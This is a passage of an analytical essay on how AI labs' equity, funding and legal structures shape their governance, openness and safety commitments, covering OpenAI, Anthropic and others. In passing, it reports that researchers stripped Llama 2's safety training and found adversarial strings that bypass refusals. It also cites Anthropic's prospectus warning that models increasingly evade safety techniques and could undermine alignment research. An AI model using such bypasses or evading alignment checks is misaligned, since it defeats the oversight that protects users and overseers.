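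Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating with the four directors and Microsoft, without success. Early on Monday, Microsoft said it would hire both men to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's staff then sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

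The letter accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and said Microsoft had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees" (South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). It also alleged the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

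That was a defensible statement of the directors' legal duty, because they owed nothing to investors or staff that could override the charity's purpose. But holding out would not have stopped the research. The nonprofit would have kept the code and the models, while the researchers would have carried on with similar work at Microsoft, which no charity controlled. Microsoft would also have had the computers and a licence to everything short of AGI.

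Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the dismissal. The nonprofit kept all its formal powers, since the old directors had agreed to the new board, but in practice it could not use its most important power, dismissing the chief executive, against the wishes of the staff.

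### Why the staff signed

When the board dismissed Altman, the staff were about to sell some of their units to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Press reports put the valuation at about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Sacra's *Fundraising Fuels OpenAI Employee Upside* argues that people stayed at OpenAI because most of their pay depended on Altman's ability to keep raising the company's valuation, which made their units worth more.

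OpenAI's staff also risked little by making the threat. Kevin Scott of Microsoft publicly promised them jobs that matched their compensation. They would keep their units if the threat worked, and would otherwise still have well-paid work alongside most of their colleagues.

But the pending sale cannot explain all of the nearly 750 signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 370 signers had joined within the previous ten months. If the sale had the same two-year rule as the later one to SoftBank, none of them could have taken part. They held units that might become valuable, so money may still have influenced them, but much less directly.

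The board had also given the staff very little reason to trust its decision. Toner did not explain it fully in public until much later. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Former directors and executives gave examples, such as the board learning of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Particle News). An employee who had heard none of this in November 2023 could reasonably conclude that four people had wrecked the company over a quarrel.

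Sutskever knew the board's case well, having written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He signed the letter anyway, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. That motive is hard to separate from money, because his own units would have become worthless if OpenAI had been destroyed. But a researcher could have good reason to sign without being greedy or trusting Altman. Once 500 people had threatened to leave, even someone who privately sided with the board could expect to have few colleagues left if they stayed.

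So the letter is poor evidence that 97 percent of the staff thought the dismissal wrong. Money probably made the revolt faster and more united, but the board's silence and Microsoft's offer might have been enough to cause it by themselves. A board that wants to survive such a decision must be able to explain it to the staff within hours, which OpenAI's directors could not or would not do.

### The 2024 exit agreements

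Equity also gave OpenAI power over individual employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign or broke the agreement, they could lose their vested equity, the units they had already earned by working there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the units he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

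Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

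OpenAI could put pressure on former staff without cancelling their units, by excluding them from tender offers. They could sell only in those offers, so exclusion would make their units almost useless. The documents Vox published gave OpenAI both powers. Former employees could take part in all three sales in the table above, but they still depended on OpenAI to organise the next one. A stock market listing ends that dependence, because shareholders can then sell through a broker without asking a former employer.

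The agreements were particularly damaging at a company whose outside overseers knew so little. A departing safety researcher may be the only person who knows about a danger and is free to tell the public. Under these terms, speaking could cost that person millions of dollars, and the threat could keep them quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

### Anthropic's pledges and donation matching

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and all seven Anthropic co-founders pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported. In the prospectus for the November listing, the pledge is 80 percent of their personal equity in Anthropic, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

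The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, these were worth $140 billion, making their 80 percent pledge worth $112 billion. In January, Forbes had estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. The pledge grew more than fivefold in ten months only because the company's value rose, and it could shrink as easily if that value fell.

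No charity could sue to collect this money. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, for instance if the charity has spent money in reliance on it, but nobody has named a charity that could rely on these pledges. The founders also cannot sell most of their shares yet, because their lock-up lasts up to a year after the listing.

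The staff programme is further along. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, and the company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge to charity and one for every share that newer staff pledge, according to plan documents filed with the prospectus. Canelakes reports TechCrunch's estimates that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic will add $53 billion, at $95 a share. That is $2.30 for every dollar pledged, so most of the pledged stock seems to qualify for the higher rate. The match equals about 3 percent of the company, and the other shareholders in effect pay for it.

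Many staff will put their shares into donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity, which legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it should go. Employees cannot take back shares they have put into such a fund, so these gifts are binding, unlike the founders' pledge. But the funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay in them for years.

Delay matters more than usual if AGI is close. A forum comment, *This is a good way to think about it*, raises the concern that busy Anthropic employees will put off their decisions "until the singularity has come and gone", and notes that billionaires who make pledges are often slow to fulfil them. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI's mixture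 of danger and promise to make these donors feel more urgency.

Even if the founders keep their pledge, it only partly addresses Amodei's worry about concentration, because seven people would still choose where $112 billion went and keep their say over the Class F vote.

### A stake in moving fast

The best argument for staff equity is that a laboratory without it would lose its researchers. OpenAI's founders wanted a for-profit arm partly to attract top talent, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). At a valuation of $500 billion, OpenAI could match a $100 million offer from Meta with 0.02 percent of its shares, while a charity would have to raise the whole sum in donations.

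Supporters can also argue that staff who own part of a company are better placed to resist its other investors, because they understand the technology and the company cannot easily replace them. Some have used that position to ask for caution. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to a headline published alongside 李's *IPO前再套现* on a Chinese financial news site. Their appeal to the government is telling, because a limit on every company would reduce the value of their shares much less than a pause by their employer alone.

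In the one full test so far, however, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, the staff and the investors both wanted him back, and both stood to lose if the board won. Employees' stakes have grown since then. At Musk's trial, Brockman said his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, who has long worked on safety at OpenAI, acknowledged under questioning by Musk's lawyers that his was worth more than $10 million. If halting a model cut the share price by a fifth, someone with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million. That person might still support the halt, but would have an unusually strong reason to look for flaws in the evidence for it.

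The timing of share sales can make this conflict worse. Most of Anthropic's staff cannot sell until 17 May 2027, or somewhat earlier if the company's first-quarter results trigger an early release. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back a model in April, thousands of employees would be weeks away from their first chance to sell on the open market. Those employees will probably also have votes on whether the trust survives. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the listing, Anthropic itself was worried about money coming before the mission.

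Pledging to give the money away weakens a founder's personal financial motive but may add a charitable one. A founder with 240 million shares had about $20 billion at the offer price and would keep $4 billion after honouring the pledge. If the share price then fell by a fifth, the founder would lose $800 million and the charities $3.2 billion. A founder who expects that money to save lives could feel more justified in releasing a model quickly than one who wants it only for personal use.

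A laboratory could reduce the problem by paying only cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe. Paying thirty people $10 million each would cost $300 million a year, or about a quarter of one percent of the $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its listing and private share sale. Their own savings would then not depend on their judgments, though they would still have friends and colleagues with fortunes in the laboratory's shares, and they could still be overruled.

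## Effects on openness and safety work

Founders of AGI groups have often defended their choice of structure by saying it would keep research open or make it safer. Openness is easier to check than safety, because anyone can see what a group has released. It is also a matter of degree, since a group can publish a paper, code or model weights and keep the others secret. A paper explains how a system works, code saves other researchers from rebuilding it, and weights let people run and alter the finished model without paying to train it.

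### OpenAI's retreat from publishing

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It linked this to being a nonprofit with no shareholders. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup." Sutskever's email said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing helped with recruitment for the time being.

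OpenAI was then purely a charity, with no investors and nothing to sell, so its leaders had accepted the retreat from openness before they had a financial reason to. The remark about recruitment does suggest one effect of the funding, since freedom to publish was one of the few things a charity could offer to compete with Google's salaries and shares.

| Model | What OpenAI described | Weights |
|---|---|---|
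| GPT-2 (2019) | Size, design and training method | Released in four stages over nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Size, design and training method | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results, but not size, data or training method | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Size and design, but not the training data | Released |

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger and larger versions through 2019, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product that the delay could protect, though some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt.

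With GPT-3, OpenAI began to cite money as a reason for not releasing a model openly. It sold access instead, and said that the income would pay for research, that few people had the computers to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for disclosing so little about the model. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important of the two for the moment, and that OpenAI had been wrong to favour openness.

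In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed. Before the release, it retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk.

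OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights in 2023 but released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. Its legal form cannot explain the change, because it was a capped-profit company under a nonprofit's control both times. Greater competition can explain it, since OpenAI was well ahead in early 2023 but was losing developers to free models by 2025.

### Who releases weights

Other laboratories don't divide neatly by funding either:

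| Main source of money | Has released weights of its leading models | Has kept its leading models or research private |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and grants | EleutherAI, Allen Institute for AI | MIRI |
| Outside investors | Mistral, for some models | Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence |
| A larger or related business | DeepSeek, Meta's Llama models | Google DeepMind's Gemini models |

Earlier groups varied just as much in openness. The Singularity Institute gave up open source while it was funded by donations, and Novamente, a company, released the code that became OpenCog.

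Funding seems to matter more for how complete a release is. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, and later became a nonprofit. It and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, have both published their training data and many intermediate versions of their models as well as the final weights. DeepSeek and Meta have released weights and detailed papers but kept most of their data private. Nonprofits have no customers to lose by publishing everything. But companies also have a legal reason to keep data secret, because a published list of sources would help copyright holders sue.

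Nonprofits also have less to release. A cloud company donated the computing for EleutherAI's 2022 model, which had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3 had two years earlier. Even if a group that depends on donated computing releases everything it makes, the public may still have no open version of the best technology.

What a company sells explains its openness better than who owns it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Liang said that year that secrecy would protect DeepSeek only briefly, and that publishing attracted talented people. DeepSeek does sell access, but it had High-Flyer's money and could afford to let others offer the same model. Mistral, a French start-up with venture funding, gave away its first model in September 2023. Five months later its investors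 had the same legal rights, but it had a stronger model that people would pay for, and it reserved that one for paying customers.

Competition can therefore push companies toward either openness or secrecy. A company with the best model loses money by giving it away, while one that is behind can win users and drive down the leader's prices by doing so. Fear of misuse explains the secrecy around GPT-2 and at MIRI better than competition does, and it probably contributed to Anthropic's policy. But it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI became more willing to release weights as models grew more capable.

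### Is openness safer?

Open weights let outsiders look for faults that a company has missed or may not want to disclose. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of 16 models with 154 saved versions of each, so that researchers could study how abilities and errors develop during training. Companies that sell access to a model rarely allow this kind of study. Open weights also prevent any single company or government from deciding who may use a technology.

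People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The same year, a team including Zico Kolter, who now chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, used open models to find seemingly meaningless strings of text that made the models answer dangerous requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The companies learned of a serious weakness from this research, but attackers could use the method too.

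The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working attacks, for as little as $50 a run. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. Such an order can work only while a company controls every copy of the model. But the episode also supports the case for openness, because one department was able to cut off everyone's access at once.

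Openness can also speed up a race. Bostrom argued in 2017 that sharing research shrinks the leader's advantage, which leaves it less time to spend on safety before a competitor overtakes it. Google's experience fits this argument. It published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI built its language models on it, and Google then had to hurry in response to ChatGPT.

A laboratory cannot recall published weights, so releasing them in stages makes sense when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, even though the fears about GPT-2 turned out to be exaggerated. The drawback is that outsiders must rely on what the laboratory chooses to tell them about its safety work.

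### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Safety promises rarely include a number, so this one is easier to test than most.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept its 20 percent computing pledge to its AI safety team. About six people familiar with the team said the team's computing budget never came close to that share, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. A *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

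OpenAI never made clear whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year, according to one source cited by Quartz. Because the pledge covered only computing secured by July 2023, the team's share of OpenAI's total computing would also shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing a year at that point, and its use doubled annually from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, it would use 1,500 units in total. Under the first reading, the team would get 20 units a year, or 5.3 percent of the total. Under the second, it would get 5 units a year, or 1.3 percent. Even the second reading would have given the team 5 percent of OpenAI's computing in the first year, so if the *New Yorker*'s figure is right, the team probably received less than either reading required.

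In a 2024 letter to members of Congress, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety generally rather than to one team. Few people had understood it that way in 2023, when Shapira wrote in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that the computing power was for the Superalignment team. Outsiders would need a breakdown of how OpenAI uses its computing power to know whether it has kept the broader promise.

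Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), at least eight more people who worked on AGI safety had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout this period, and its board could legally have ordered the company to give the team its chips. But most of the directors from July 2023 had left by the end of November, after the board dismissed Altman and he returned. Nobody outside the company had a right to enforce the pledge. OpenAI needed the same chips to serve ChatGPT's customers and train its next model, and an ordinary company would also have been tempted to use them for that. Control by a nonprofit was not enough to protect the safety budget, but it is unclear whether another structure would have done better, since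 no competitor had made a comparable pledge.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Money and control | Overall | Governance | Existential safety |
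|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors, with a trust that elects directors | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Investors, with a nonprofit that appoints directors | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet | C | C− | D |
| Meta | Listed company with a controlling founder | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Investors | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of Alibaba | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | F | F | F |
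| DeepSeek | Founder and his hedge fund | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Investors | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. Grades in this area were also no higher than D in the previous edition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found it "jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

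The two companies with special bodies to protect their missions came first and second, as supporters of those bodies would predict. But Anthropic, which ranked first, and Mistral, which ranked last, both grew on investors' money. Subsidiaries and divisions of larger companies range from C to F. How a company raises money is therefore a poor predictor of its grade.

Using the index to judge structures is also somewhat circular. One of its governance indicators is whether a company's legal form includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, so Anthropic gets credit for having a trust, whatever the trust achieves. Averaging the published letter grades without governance cuts Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by only about a quarter, so the trust's existence alone doesn't account for the lead.

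Companies score better on other indicators if they answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey or endorsed the 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. This may make DeepSeek and Mistral look worse than they are. DeepSeek got a D− for sharing information about its safety practices even though anyone can download its models, while Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, got a B+.

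The index found that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative. The four companies have different structures, none of which prevented the retreat, so competition, which they all faced, is the likelier cause.

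Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. It had promised never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). A newsletter article, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month at a valuation of $380 billion, and that SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety policies, had cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The lower scores clearly did not deter investors, but that isn't evidence that investors asked for the changes. Kaplan's explanation would apply just as well to a laboratory with no investors.

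### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is a good place to look for a company's real priorities, because investors can sue if it misleads them. The State of AI makes this point about Anthropic, for which talking about danger had previously been an easy way to stand out from competitors.

Anthropic's prospectus does not promise to put safety above profit. The company defines its public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but like any public benefit corporation, it must balance this against its shareholders' interests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also states that its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure.

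Anthropic's S-1 is frank about some of the dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. The models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, and the company warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mowshowitz still thinks the document understates the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

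Anthropic has made it fairly clear that it does not plan to pause alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the whole industry must slow down, but he committed Anthropic to only one step by itself, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He said limits on the speed of progress would need agreement among companies, and then among governments. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus.

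The two documents are harder to reconcile on AI that builds better AI. Amodei wrote that this "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan and saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Both can be sincere if Amodei wants a rule that binds everyone and expects to compete hard until there is one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits on such self-improvement. He also described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise Anthropic dropped in February was stricter because it required proof of safety before training, whereas the new one applies only if the company loses faith in its whole approach.

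In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit that slows every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position, so the proposal would disadvantage Anthropic less than pausing alone would.

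Anthropic's structure does affect one important decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is good enough. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies create most of the danger anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment. To enforce the trust's terms, outside shareholders need at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

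Sharma suggests that boards estimate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. A rough estimate for Anthropic can start from the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue rose by 45 percent to $16.8 billion. If delaying a model had kept revenue flat that quarter, Anthropic would have missed about $5.2 billion, or 4 percent of the $131 billion it had on hand. The greater loss would have been customers and researchers who left for competitors, because money could not guarantee winning them back. The State of AI recounts that Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

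OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own in 2026, despite its lower grades. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz had thought that most of the people at OpenAI who worried about losing control of AI had left, and was surprised that it went first. Two weeks is short, and a company that has just had a serious problem has more reason to stop than its competitors do. Still, anyone predicting the first pause from the companies' charters or grades would probably have chosen Anthropic.

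### What a fair comparison would need

The effects of a company's structure are hard to judge, partly because founders choose the structure and staff choose where to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and designed a company around their worries about safety, so its higher grades may reflect those worries more than its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Leike and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, which strengthened Anthropic's safety research and weakened OpenAI's without any change to either company's charter.

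Following one company through a change of structure avoids some of this. OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute gave the company a C that July and another C a year later. Over the same period, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind rose from C− to C, so OpenAI's grade held steady relative to Anthropic's but fell by a third of a grade relative to Google DeepMind's. Neither comparison is good evidence of the restructuring's effect, because the institute added indicators on military work and serious incidents between the two assessments, and letter grades hide small changes. The attorneys general's safety conditions also took effect with the restructuring, so even a clear change in OpenAI's grade could have come from those conditions rather than the new shares.

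Better evidence would start with measures that don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. Useful ones include the share of computing used for safety research, how long safety concerns delayed each model's release, who decided on the delay, and how often executives overruled their safety advisers. Auditors would have to define these the same way for every company and collect them for several years before and after a change of ownership. They would also need to compare companies with similarly capable models, because a laboratory whose models are far behind has fewer dangerous releases to delay.

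Only a few laboratories are close enough to the frontier to compare, and they react to one another. If Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI then rushed to take its customers, a simple comparison would suggest that Anthropic's structure made it cautious and OpenAI's made it hasty, even though Anthropic's delay had caused OpenAI's rush. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could begin to collect such figures, but they would need the same access at its competitors to learn whether its structure makes any difference.
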